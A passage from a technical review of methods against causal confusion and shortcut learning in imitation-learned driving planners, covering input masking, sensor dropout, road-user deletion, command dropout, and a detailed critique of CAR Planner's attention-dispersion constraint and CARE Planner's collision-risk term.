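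They also tested plain dropout by running the same network with nothing masked. It helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than choosing a mask did. Of the three games, it helped only in UpNDown. The lack of improvement in the other two is fairly direct evidence that a network trained with recognisable gaps can still use a shortcut when all its inputs are present, though the gains in the other tasks show that this does not always happen.

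Uniform sampling hides each true cause in half of the training examples, so the network learns many policies from misleading targets. The search limits the harm by discarding these policies, but it works well only if the factors separate causes from nuisance variables. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar inputs with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Expert queries were also ineffective in the Atari games.

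Wen and colleagues, whose own method adversarially removes information about past actions, object that the test environments are simplified and that the search requires interaction with the environment. Searching by trial would require a car to drive with many wrong masks, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search with experiments that set the system's starting state. Its rule for masking observations needs no expert queries or rewards. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the rule never masks an observation that influences the expert, which would rule out misleading targets of this kind. They tested it on CartPole and Reacher, two control systems far simpler than traffic.

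### Hiding image regions that share a code

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, a method for images that needs no interaction. OREO first trains a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a grid of cells and replaces each cell's feature vector with the nearest of 512 learned prototypes, or codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.

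The policy then learns by imitation with its own image encoder, which starts from the autoencoder's weights. For each training image, OREO draws one random number per code instead of one per cell. If $q(i)$ is the code of cell $i$, the mask for that cell is

$$M_i=m_{q(i)},\qquad m_k=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability } p\\1&\text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases}$$

so all cells with the same code disappear together. The main experiments use $p=0.5$ and scale up the remaining features as ordinary dropout does.

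Park and colleagues compared OREO with plain imitation, ordinary dropout and DropBlock, which hides random square blocks of cells. They tested them on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, and on four tasks in the driving simulator CARLA. Each CARLA policy learned from 150 demonstrations. An Atari score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a human player. CARLA scores are the percentage of routes completed.

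| Training | Atari mean | Atari median | Straight | One turn | Navigation | Navigation with moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 73.2 | 44.1 | 75.0 | 43.0 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Dropout | 79.0 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 59.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| DropBlock | 91.7 | 49.8 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| OREO | 105.6 | 51.2 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 35.7 | 30.0 |

The Atari results fit the argument for dropping larger units, since blocks do better than single cells and coded regions do better than blocks. But OREO's gain over plain imitation is 32 points in the mean and only 7 in the median, so a minority of games account for much of it. OREO's raw score is 523 in Enduro, a driving game, where plain imitation scores 241, but only 181 in Asterix, where plain imitation scores 292.

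In CARLA, DropBlock does worse than ordinary dropout on all four tasks, so hiding a larger area is not enough by itself. OREO has the highest average on every task, but its lead over ordinary dropout on the two navigation tasks is 4 to 5 points, within the spread between the four training runs.

In the same 27 games, de Haan and colleagues' masks had a mean score of 71.7 without trial runs, slightly below plain imitation, and trial runs raised the score only a little. Park and colleagues suspect that the compressed factors did not separate the objects in the images well enough.

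OREO hides an opponent or an oncoming car as readily as the printed number, and keeps the expert's action as the target. Park and colleagues want the policy to use every object, and do not try to identify causes. They accept that some training examples lack the object that mattered. OREO offers some accidental protection because it sets the hidden cells to zero instead of filling them with background, so a hidden car may leave a car-shaped hole that does not look like an empty road. Neighbouring cells may also contain traces of the car, since the encoder processes the whole image before OREO applies the mask.

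Both effects should also make it easier for the network to keep using a shortcut. But performance on eight of the games rose as the drop rate increased from 0.25 to 0.75, so misleading targets did not outweigh the benefit there. Those games had a very strong artificial shortcut, so the balance could differ in ordinary driving.

### Dropping whole sensors

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to sensors in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*. Their policy drove in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with three input sources: the car's physical state (such as its velocity and track position), a laser range finder and a front camera. At each training step, sensor dropout picks one of the seven non-empty subsets of these sources with equal probability, so each source is present four times out of seven. Keeping at least one source is important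 when there are so few. If training dropped each source independently with probability one half, the policy would have no input in one step out of eight on average.

Ordinary dropout scales up the remaining inputs by a fixed factor. Sensor dropout uses a factor that depends on which sensors remain,

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i}K_i}{\sum_{i\ \text{present}}K_i},$$

where $K_i$ is the number of features from sensor $i$. The camera supplies 87.9 per cent of the features, so when it is missing, the others are about eight times larger than usual. This keeps the total input to the next layer at roughly the same level.

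This method avoids misleading targets because the policy uses reinforcement learning rather than imitation. If the camera is off, the reward still depends on what the car did, so the policy learns the best action it can find with the remaining sensors. The tests were also easy because the track had no obstacles or other cars, and all three sensors gave overlapping information about where the road went.

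When Liu and colleagues removed the camera input, performance dropped sharply for policies trained without dropout or with ordinary dropout, but the policy trained with sensor dropout could still drive using only the physical state. In their best-known result, noisy sensors lowered the score by 9.8 per cent with sensor dropout and by 51.7 per cent for the baseline. This is weaker evidence because the baseline was a set of separate single-sensor policies with a controller to choose between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping sensors.

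They also measured how sensitive the policy's actions were to small changes in its inputs. In the test environment, sensor dropout lowered the ratio of sensitivity to the physical state and laser over sensitivity to the camera from 1.72 to 1.09 for one learning algorithm and from 1.47 to 1.17 for another, so the policy used its inputs more evenly. But the ratio alone would have been misleading about what happens when a sensor fails. Without sensor dropout, the policy drove badly without the camera, even though it was more sensitive to small changes in the physical state and laser.

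An additional loss term discourages learning a separate policy for each set of inputs. It penalises differences between the actions the policy chooses when different sensors are missing, using the best of the current choices as the target. For the first algorithm, the variance of the steering action across sensor subsets was 0.118 without sensor dropout, 0.082 with it and 0.014 with the extra term. Forcing agreement makes sense when every sensor can locate the track. In traffic, it would be dangerous if only the camera could detect a pedestrian, because the policy would have to choose similar actions with and without that information.

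Sensor dropout can help only if another sensor has the missing information. *PRIX* (2025) describes a planner that uses only cameras and lists sensor failure among its weaknesses.

### Deleting road users that did not matter

In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) limit misleading targets by asking people which road users mattered. Their benchmark tests motion forecasting, which means predicting a vehicle's path without controlling it. The models predict the path of the recording vehicle itself, so the task resembles open-loop planning, and better results are not direct evidence of better driving.

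Five people labelled each scene in the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, marking every car, cyclist or pedestrian that could have influenced the driver, including any they were unsure about. Roelofs and colleagues treated a road user as relevant if at least one of the five had marked it. On average, 13 per cent of the road users in a scene were relevant. Of the relevant road users, 24 per cent were marked by only one labeller, which suggests how subjective the judgement is.

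The caution is necessary because an object's relevance can depend on which other objects are removed with it. If two pedestrians block the road, the driver still has a reason to stop when either one is removed, but not when both are. A method that tests each pedestrian separately could therefore label both as irrelevant.

Each model produces six candidate paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest candidate. Deleting all irrelevant road users raised the average error of one model, MultiPath++, only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error fell in 43 per cent of scenes, which offset much of the increase in the others. The average change per scene, ignoring its direction, was 0.141 metres. Across all the models, deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error by an average of 0.131 metres per scene, almost as much as deleting the relevant ones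 (0.145 metres).

This does not mean the models treated both kinds alike. Irrelevant road users are far more numerous, and deleting them leaves unusually empty scenes. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, the change was 0.051 metres for the irrelevant ones, about a third of the change for the relevant ones. In some scenes, the models' predictions broke the rules of the road layout after the deletion. The models may have been using parked cars instead of the map to work out where the road went.

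Roelofs and colleagues then trained versions of MultiPath++ with road users randomly deleted from the scenes, using a deletion probability of 0.1. Two versions used no human labels. One could delete any road user whose path the benchmark does not ask models to predict, and the other could delete only those that were also stationary. A third version used the labels to delete only irrelevant road users. Because this third version needed labelled scenes for training, they added 30,000 validation scenes to the training set and compared the version with a separate baseline trained on the same data.

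| Training | Error, original scenes (m) | Error, irrelevant road users deleted (m) | Average change per scene (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletions | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 |
| Any of these road users | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.209 |
| Stationary road users only | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.183 |
| Baseline with extra scenes | 0.395 | 0.408 | 0.150 |
| Labelled irrelevant only | 0.373 | 0.389 | 0.138 |

Deleting any of these road users made the model slightly less sensitive but also less accurate. Deleting only stationary ones made it both less sensitive and more accurate. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that stationary road users are less likely to have influenced the driver, which fits the argument about misleading targets. Deletion rates of 0.5 and 0.8 worked less well than 0.1, which we would also expect if some deletions removed the reason for the driver's behaviour. Some stationary road users do influence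 the driver, however, such as a car parked in the lane.

The human labels brought a smaller gain. They reduced the change per scene by 8 per cent and the error on the original scenes by about 6 per cent, so much of the drop in sensitivity may come from the model being more accurate.

Contrastive training also avoids a misleading target, because it doesn't require a trajectory for the altered scene. In PLUTO, Cheng, Chen and Chen remove the vehicle in front and train the network to distinguish the altered scene from the original. *AlignDrive* (2026) argues that such training affects planning only indirectly. Its method alters the detected road users and adjusts how far the ego vehicle should travel, so the target changes with the scene.

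### Commands, images and ego state in recent driving models

Recent vision-language driving models take camera images and a text instruction such as "turn left". Some are trained with inputs dropped for almost the opposite reason, to make the model depend more on an instruction it tends to ignore. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, 2025) found that planners ignored over 30 per cent of commands at intersections when the command differed from the one the expert had followed. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that performance was about the same with the command set to "Unknown" as with the correct command.

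Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Centroid Steering*, drop the command in 30 per cent of training examples. The model $F$ therefore learns to plan from the images $I$ both with a command $c$ and without one, which they write as $\varnothing$. When it drives, a technique called classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the two plans:

$$\hat Y=F(I,\varnothing)+w\,\big[F(I,c)-F(I,\varnothing)\big].$$

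If the command moves a planned point 1 metre to the left and $w$ is 3, the point moves 3 metres to the left in the guided plan. The method relies on the model behaving differently when the command is missing.

Planning twice almost doubles the computing time, so Hu and colleagues developed a faster version that shifts the model's internal features by a fixed amount for each command. On Bench2Drive, the success rate was 65.8 per cent for the model they built on, 70.9 per cent with guidance applied to the internal features and 71.2 per cent with the faster version. They did not include a model trained with dropped commands and run without guidance in their main comparison, so the effect of dropping commands alone is unknown. They also found that drop rates above 0.5 could make the model follow commands less well.

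*Vega* (2026) likewise drops text, image and action tokens in training so that its driving model can use guidance. *SCAP* (2026), which is closer to the original aim, randomly masks image and language tokens while training robot-control models, because their training data tends to make them rely on the images and neglect the instruction.

Other models can drive without a measured ego state. *VLGA* (2026) describes a model whose perception module predicts the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. Its planner can use either these predictions or the true values. Cercola and colleagues mention VaVAM, which plans from video without an explicit ego-state input. Neither design fully prevents the shortcut, because a network that can estimate speed from images can also extrapolate it.

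Wu more directly addresses why planners neglect commands. Existing datasets pair each scene with a single command, so a planner can often predict the route from the images alone. Wu's dataset adds the other feasible commands to 14,918 intersection scenes, along with the route each one requires. Training on it made several planners follow commands more reliably. Because each route matches its command, the planner never trains on a target that contradicts its input.

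## Limiting how far attention concentrates on a few channels

Dropout hides some of the ego state during training but does not restrict how the network weights the remaining channels. CAR Planner, by Jiyun Kim and Kyunghwan Choi, keeps all six channels at every training step and limits how far the attention weights can depart from an even spread. It builds on PlanTF's architecture and replaces random token deletion with this dispersion constraint. Kim and Choi call excessive concentration of attention "attention collapse" and treat it as the form shortcut learning takes in an attention-based planner.

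The work exists in several versions, and the main results have not been through journal review. *Mitigating Attention Collapse via Mean-Deviation Constrained Optimization* (Kim and Choi, 2025), accepted by the robotics conference RiTA, introduced the constraint as Mean-Deviation Constrained Attention. *CAR Planner* appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the researchers' laboratory lists the revised 2026 manuscript as submitted to *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*. *Robust Imitation Learning with Attention Constraints and Risk Awareness for Motion Planning* (Kim, 2026), a master's thesis at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, adds a penalty on collision risk. *CARE Planner* (Kim and Choi, 2026), submitted to the International Federation of Automatic Control, presents the combined method.

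### The limit and how training enforces it

As in PlanTF, a single learned query assigns an attention weight $\alpha_i$ to each of the six channels, and the weights sum to one. An even spread would give every channel 1/6. *CAR Planner* measures the departure from it by the mean absolute difference,

$$d(\alpha)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left|\alpha_i-\frac{1}{6}\right| .$$

Equal weights give $d=0$. If one channel holds all the weight, one of the six differences is 5/6 and the other five are 1/6 each, so $d=10/36\approx0.278$. In the earlier example where speed had 80 per cent of the weight, $d$ is 0.21.

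Training averages $d$ over the $N$ examples in a batch and requires the average to stay at or below 0.12:

$$D(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}d\big(\alpha^{(n)}\big),\qquad g(\theta)=D(\theta)-0.12\le 0 .$$

The simplest way to encourage this would be to add a multiple of $D$ to the loss. But an engineer can't tell in advance how concentrated attention will be for a given multiple, and may have to try several. The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) lets the engineer set the limit and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training. Kim and Choi minimise

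$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,[g]_+ +\frac{\rho}{2}\,[g]_+^2,\qquad [g]_+=\max(0,g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, and $\rho$ is 3 throughout. After each step of the optimiser, the multiplier changes to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,[g]_+\big).$$

Suppose the first batch has an average of 0.20. The violation is 0.08, and since $\lambda$ is still zero, the penalty is $1.5\times0.08^2=0.0096$. The multiplier then rises by $3\times0.08$ to 0.24. If the next batch also averages 0.20, the penalty is $0.24\times0.08+0.0096=0.0288$, three times as large for the same violation. After a hundred such batches, $\lambda$ would be 24. The penalty for a persistent violation therefore keeps growing until the network spreads its attention.

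In this published update, $\lambda$ can never decrease, because $[g]_+$ is never negative. The outer maximum has no effect. The standard update for an inequality constraint uses the signed value, $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\lambda+\rho g)$, so the multiplier falls again when the batch average is below the limit. Five successive batches show the difference:

| Batch average | $g$ | $\lambda$ after published update | $\lambda$ after standard update |
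|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | +0.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.13 | +0.01 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The difference matters because batches vary. Suppose the average settles at the limit, with half the batches 0.01 above it and half 0.01 below. The standard multiplier then stays roughly constant, while the published one grows by an average of 0.015 per batch, or 15 over a thousand batches. The growing penalty pushes attention towards an even spread until almost every batch is under the limit, so the typical batch probably ends up somewhat below 0.12. This need not harm the planner, but it changes what $\lambda$ means. The standard multiplier settles at the rate at which loosening the limit would reduce the task loss, whereas the published one is 3 times the sum of all violations so far.

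Kim plots $\lambda$ over training. It rises and then levels off, which shows that the constraint was active and that violations had become small or rare by the end. The plot is the best evidence that the method controls attention on the training data.

### What the limit permits

Let $E$ be the total excess of the favoured channels above 1/6. The other channels fall short by the same total, so $d=2E/6=E/3$. At the limit of 0.12, $E$ is 0.36, and the largest possible combined weight follows from adding 0.36 to an even share:

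| Number of favoured channels | Even share | Largest combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 53% |
| 2 | 33% | 69% |
| 3 | 50% | 86% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% |

One channel can therefore have more weight than the other five combined, and the three motion channels (speed, acceleration and steering angle) can together have 86 per cent of the weight. The planner may also give two channels no weight, since four channels that share all the weight equally have a $d$ of only 0.111. Kim and Choi allow this deliberately because they want the network to keep favouring the more informative channels.

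These figures apply to an example whose own $d$ is 0.12, but training limits only the batch average. If 43 per cent of the examples had fully collapsed attention and the rest had perfectly even attention, the average would be $0.43\times0.278\approx0.12$. In a batch of 32, the size Kim and Choi use, that allows up to 13 collapsed examples. This is a serious gap in the method because the dangerous moments are rare. The few seconds in which a human begins to brake for a red light make up far less than 43 per cent of driving, so a planner could attend only to its speed in all of those scenes and still meet the limit.

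When a batch exceeds the limit, the penalty pushes every example in it towards an even spread. Suppose half the examples have a $d$ of 0.05 and half have 0.25. The average is 0.15, above the limit of 0.12, so the penalty also flattens the attention in the examples that were well under the limit. Applying the limit to each example separately, by averaging $[d(\alpha^{(n)})-0.12]_+$ over the batch, would avoid this. It would also stop even spreads in some examples from offsetting collapses in others.

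Attention modules often have several heads, each with its own set of weights. Kim names the use of a single multiplier for all heads as a limitation, because it may flatten heads that need no correction and fail to correct one that has collapsed. The formula for $d$ also does not specify how to combine heads. If training averaged the weights over heads before calculating $d$, six heads that each attended to a different single channel would count as a perfectly even spread.

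### Comparison with an entropy penalty

A more common way to discourage concentrated attention is to reward entropy, a measure of spread from information theory. For the six weights it is

$$H(\alpha)=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\ln\alpha_i ,$$

which is zero when one channel holds all the weight and reaches its maximum of $\ln 6\approx1.79$ when the weights are equal. The training loss becomes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\beta H$, averaged over the batch, with a fixed coefficient $\beta$.

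This penalty pushes the weights towards equality even when attention is already well spread. Kim and Choi's penalty disappears below the limit, where the imitation loss alone determines the weights. This advantage comes from using a limit instead of a permanent penalty, and has little to do with the choice of $d$. Engineers could also get it by requiring the entropy to stay above some value and enforcing this with the ALM.

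The two measures also disagree about which weights are too concentrated. If one channel has 53 per cent of the weight and the other five share the rest equally, $d$ is 0.12 and the entropy is 1.45. If four channels have 25 per cent each and two have nothing, $d$ falls to 0.11 and the entropy to 1.39. The second set of weights is therefore more even by the mean difference but more concentrated by entropy, which is especially sensitive to channels with almost no weight. An engineer mainly worried about one dominant channel might prefer $d$, and one worried about neglected channels might prefer entropy.

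Both measures are slow to correct a nearly complete collapse because training changes the attention scores, and the softmax responds very little to them when one weight is close to 1. If the other five channels share the remaining weight equally, the derivative of $d$ with respect to the leading channel's score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/3$. This falls by a factor of 16, from 0.053 at a weight of 0.8 to 0.003 at a weight of 0.99. The corresponding derivative for entropy falls by a factor of about 8. The ALM can compensate because $\lambda$ keeps growing while the violation lasts, but a fixed $\beta$ cannot.

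Kim and Choi compared their constraint with an entropy penalty on Badge-MNIST, a handwriting-classification task. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides the attention scores by a constant to flatten the weights, though a network can undo this by learning larger scores. They report that the constraint improved accuracy and made attention more selective, and that the improvement held across random seeds. On nuPlan, they compared their planner with only one other. Neither the *CAR Planner* manuscript nor Kim's thesis tests an entropy penalty on driving, so there is no evidence that the mean-difference constraint works better than an entropy penalty in a planner.

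### Closed-loop scores

Kim and Choi compare CAR Planner with PlanTF and with Base, the planner with neither dropout nor a constraint. They trained all three themselves. The table also includes PLUTO without its rule-based trajectory selection.

| Planner | Random: OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS | Hard: OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR Planner | 87.67 | 85.91 | 78.31 | 86.31 | 70.81 | 66.12 |
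| PLUTO | 87.15 | 86.60 | 77.96 | 81.89 | 70.28 | 56.70 |
| PlanTF | 86.27 | 85.23 | 79.36 | 83.34 | 70.03 | 59.83 |
| Base | 86.64 | 80.01 | 74.48 | 82.48 | 65.30 | 53.11 |

CAR Planner beats Base on every score, by 3.8 to 13 points in closed loop. Its advantage over PlanTF is much narrower. On Test14-random, PlanTF leads in reactive traffic, by 79.36 to 78.31. The non-reactive scores differ by less than a point on both test sets. The only large difference is in the reactive score on Test14-hard, where CAR Planner leads by 6.29 points. It also outscores the rule-based IDM planner there, unlike PlanTF, but trails PDM-Closed by about 9 points.

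CAR Planner's lead is smaller against the scores Cheng and colleagues published for PlanTF. In those results, PlanTF scores 61.70 on Test14-hard with reactive traffic, 4.42 points below CAR Planner, but beats CAR Planner on the other three closed-loop tests. Given how much reproduced PlanTF scores vary, only the reactive result on Test14-hard might reflect a real difference.

That result is more credible because the five-channel version of CAR Planner also beats the five-channel PlanTF on this test, by 64.26 to 56.91, and because CAR Planner's gain over PlanTF is mostly in safety. Its collision score is 91.83, against 85.84 for PlanTF and 88.11 for Base, and its time-to-collision score is 86.49, against 80.88 and 81.50. State dropout had raised progress at the cost of slightly more collisions, whereas CAR Planner improves both. Yet on the same scenarios, CAR Planner scores only 0.78 points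 above PlanTF in NR-CLS, where other vehicles replay their recorded motion. A planner that had become generally better at avoiding other vehicles should also do better there.

The scores also changed between versions. Kim's thesis has lower closed-loop results for the six-channel CAR Planner. On Test14-random, NR-CLS is 84.91 instead of 85.91. On Test14-hard, NR-CLS is 69.48 instead of 70.81, and R-CLS is 64.64 instead of 66.12. With the thesis's scores, PlanTF leads on three of the four closed-loop tests. Both OLS scores and the R-CLS on Test14-random are the same to two decimal places in both documents. A newly trained network would be very unlikely to reproduce all three, so Kim and Choi may have re-evaluated the same network. The manuscript doesn't explain the change, and none of the documents reports repeated training runs on nuPlan.

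The comparison with Base is also uncertain because two sources describe Base differently. According to the manuscript, Base uses the same attention encoder as CAR Planner but without the constraint. Kim's thesis gives Base the same six scores but describes it as encoding the ego state with a small feed-forward network and no attention. One of these descriptions must be wrong. If the thesis is right, the gain over Base combines the effects of changing the encoder and adding the constraint. The same doubt then applies to Kim and Choi's replication of the gain from PlanTF's state dropout encoder, which is also a comparison with Base. The comparison between CAR Planner and PlanTF is unaffected either way because both use the attention encoder.

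### Five channels against six

To test shortcut learning more directly, Kim and Choi compared each planner's scores with five and six ego-state channels. They interpret a small ablation gap as low dependence on any one channel. These are the gaps from the manuscript's scores, with a positive number meaning that the six-channel planner did better:

| Planner | Random: OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS | Hard: OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS |
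|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.82 | 2.07 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| PlanTF | −1.54 | 1.27 | 6.64 | −0.80 | 0.76 | 2.92 |
| CAR Planner | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 2.19 | 1.86 |

CAR Planner has the smallest gap in absolute value in five of the six columns. In the sixth, NR-CLS on Test14-hard, it has the largest, at 2.19 points against 1.40 for Base and 0.76 for PlanTF. The manuscript describes CAR Planner's gaps as smaller or comparable, which is fair only if the 1.43-point difference from PlanTF counts as comparable. By that standard, most of CAR Planner's advantages in the table are also only comparable results.

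PlanTF's gap of 6.64 is the only one clearly larger than the noise, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that gaps measure shortcuts. Base has no protection against shortcuts, yet its gap on the same test is only 0.81. If gaps did measure shortcuts, state dropout would have made the planner far more dependent on the missing channel in this test and slightly less dependent on it in the other three closed-loop tests.

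The thesis bases its strongest claim on Test14-hard R-CLS results, where the gap between CAR Planner's six-channel and five-channel scores was 0.38 points. In the manuscript, the gap is 1.86 points because the six-channel score rose and the five-channel score stayed the same. This 1.48-point increase is larger than the 1.06 points that now separate CAR Planner from PlanTF.

Interpreting the gaps requires knowing how Kim and Choi produced the five-channel scores. They do not specify which channel is missing or whether they retrained the planners without it. They probably removed the steering angle and retrained, because the labels "state5" and "state6" come from Cheng and colleagues, who used them for separately trained planners and left the steering angle out of "state5". PlanTF's scores also change in the same directions in both papers. Leaving out the sixth channel raises its OLS on Test14-random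 by 1.54 points in Kim and Choi's experiment and 1.73 in Cheng and colleagues', and lowers its R-CLS by 6.64 and 4.84.

If so, the gap measures how useful the steering angle is, not how much the six-channel planner relies on it. A harmful shortcut should produce a negative closed-loop gap, because the planner would drive better without the misleading input. All twelve closed-loop gaps are positive. A planner that ignored the steering angle completely would have a gap of zero, but Base's gap suggests that the angle is mildly helpful, so reducing the gap is not an obvious improvement.

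Even if Kim and Choi had removed the steering angle from trained planners, a more even spread of attention would not necessarily have made the gap smaller. The constraint shifts weight from dominant channels to neglected ones. If Base had given the steering angle very little weight, the constraint would raise that weight, and removing the channel could then have a larger effect. The experiment also keeps speed and acceleration as inputs, so it can't show whether a planner extrapolates from them.

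### Whether a more even spread changes what the planner uses

An attention weight is an imperfect measure of influence, and here the network can offset the limit exactly. Take a planner that gives speed all the weight, so that the module's output is speed's value vector, $h=v_{\text{speed}}$. Now lower its weight to 0.53, which meets the limit in every scene. If the network makes speed's value vector 1.9 times as long and the other channels' value vectors zero, the output is

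$$0.53\times1.9\,v_{\text{speed}}+0.47\times0\approx v_{\text{speed}} .$$

The planner drives as before and depends on speed just as much. The embeddings have 128 dimensions for only six channels, which is more than enough for the network to learn such vectors.

Perfectly equal weights would not prevent this either. With every $\alpha_i$ fixed at 1/6, the output is

$$h=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}W_V\left(w_i s_i+b_i+p_i\right),$$

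which is an ordinary linear layer applied to the ego state. It can give speed a large coefficient and the other channels none. Spreading the weight can even open another route for speed to affect the plan. A change in speed also changes the attention weights themselves, and this effect is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. It is zero when speed has all the weight and close to its maximum when speed has 53 per cent.

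Any benefit must therefore come from how the constraint affects learning, as with dropout in a flexible network. The gradient that reaches speed's embedding is multiplied by speed's attention weight. A lower weight may therefore slow the learning of the shortcut while other parts of the network learn to use the map and the traffic. The constraint also limits how much the network can vary the channel weights from scene to scene, which may reduce overfitting. Both explanations are plausible, but the published experiments test neither.

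A further difficulty is that three of the six channels, the car's own position and heading, may be zero in every scene. *CAR Planner* re-centres all coordinates on the ego vehicle after the random perturbation, as PlanTF does, and these values would be zero if that includes the ego state. This is an inference from how the two papers describe their coordinates, since neither lists the values the encoder receives. But it is hard to see what else the values could be, because the car is the origin of its own frame of reference.

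With $s_i=0$, the embedding of a position or heading channel is $b_i+p_i$ in every scene, so attention to it adds a constant to the output and carries no information. Forcing weight onto these channels would then only shrink the signal from speed, acceleration and steering angle, without making the planner use its inputs more evenly. In a scene that exactly meets the limit, at least 14 per cent of the weight must go to position and heading. If one motion channel has 53 per cent and the other five channels share the rest equally, position and heading get 28 per cent. Slightly longer value vectors for the motion channels would restore the full signal.

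In the attention maps for one Test14-hard scene, PlanTF's attention gradually concentrates on a few channels, mainly acceleration, and the car crashes, while CAR Planner spreads its attention more evenly and drives safely. Kim and Choi argue that the concentration made PlanTF less sensitive to lateral cues in the car's position and heading. But if those values are always zero, they contain no lateral cues, and neglecting them can't have caused the crash. Information about where the car is in its lane comes from the map, which reaches the planner through other tokens. PlanTF may well have relied too much on acceleration in that scene.

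Testing a planner with all six weights fixed at 1/6 would show whether the learned weights matter. Applying the constraint to only the three motion channels would show whether the gain depends on giving weight to constants. The false-speed or gradient tests from other studies would show whether CAR Planner responds less to its motion channels than PlanTF does. Neither the manuscript nor the thesis reports any of these simple experiments.

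### The collision-risk term in CARE Planner

The highest scores for a planner with the dispersion constraint come from CARE Planner, but it also has a second new component. Like CAR Planner, it produces six candidate trajectories with a probability for each. For every candidate, the added module calculates the clearance to nearby road users at each of the $T$ time steps and converts it into a risk $z_t$, which is close to zero when there is ample room and grows as the gap closes. It then summarises the worst moments of candidate $k$ as

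$$r_k=\frac{1}{(1-\tau)T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(z_t-q_\tau,\;0\right),$$

where $q_\tau$ is the level of risk that the candidate stays at or below for a fraction $\tau$ of the time. The formula is based on conditional value at risk, a measure of average loss in the worst cases. Training shifts probability away from candidates with a high $r_k$.

The risk term also changes which candidate is trained on the human driver's recorded trajectory. CAR Planner trains the candidate closest to that trajectory, while CARE Planner trains the one with the best combination of high probability and low $r_k$, even if another is closer.

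As defined, $r_k$ can miss a persistent danger. If a candidate stays equally close to another car for all eight seconds, $z_t$ is the same at every step and never exceeds $q_\tau$, so $r_k$ is zero. The full conditional value at risk, $q_\tau+r_k$, would reflect the danger. Kim and Choi use only $r_k$ in *CARE Planner* because they want to measure the severity of the tail.

They report scores for each component alone and for both together. These results use the thesis's lower scores for CAR Planner.

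| Planner | Random: NR-CLS | R-CLS | Hard: NR-CLS | R-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80.01 | 74.48 | 65.30 | 53.11 |
| Constraint only (CAR Planner) | 84.91 | 78.31 | 69.48 | 64.64 |
| Risk term only | 86.05 | 80.36 | 69.65 | 59.73 |
| Both (CARE Planner) | 87.48 | 82.52 | 72.65 | 67.17 |

The last two rows give the fairer test of the constraint, because both planners have the risk term. That term contributes to CARE Planner's lead over Base or PlanTF, so the lead is not evidence for the constraint. Adding the constraint raises R-CLS on Test14-hard by 7.44 points and the other three scores by 1.4 to 3 points, which supports the view that it helps mainly in difficult scenes with reactive traffic. Kim and Choi attribute the difference to the constraint, but the planner with only the risk term is a version of Base, which this paper, like the thesis, describes as having no attention encoder.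 The 7.44 points may therefore include the effect of the encoder.

The risk term alone beats the constraint alone on three of the four tests, though by only 0.17 points on one of them. It also brings Base to within about a point of PlanTF on all four, even though nothing in it is designed to change how the planner uses its speed, acceleration or steering angle. Closed-loop gains as large as those from PlanTF's dropout can evidently come from a different source, so CAR Planner's higher scores do not by themselves show that it depends less on a few channels.

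## Penalties on what the internal representation carries

A network can offset the dispersion constraint by making one channel's value vector longer, because the constraint limits the attention weights and not the information that passes through them. Other researchers penalise or reward that information more directly. Split the planner into an encoder $E$, which turns the inputs $x$ into an internal representation $e=E(x)$, and a decoder $F$, which turns $e$ into a plan. The training loss becomes

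$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(F(e),y\big)+\alpha\,R(e),$$

where $y$ is the human's trajectory and $R$ is low when the representation has some desired property. The planner receives all its inputs in training, just as it does when it drives. It therefore has no opportunity to learn one response for complete inputs and another for incomplete ones, which is the main weakness of dropout. But engineers have to decide in advance which property $R$ should reward.

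### Removing the previous action

Wen and colleagues chose to remove information about the expert's previous action. Their policies receive two successive observations, from which a network can recover the previous action and copy it. Alongside the policy, they train a second network, the adversary $D$, to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the representation $e_t$, and they train the encoder to make that prediction fail.

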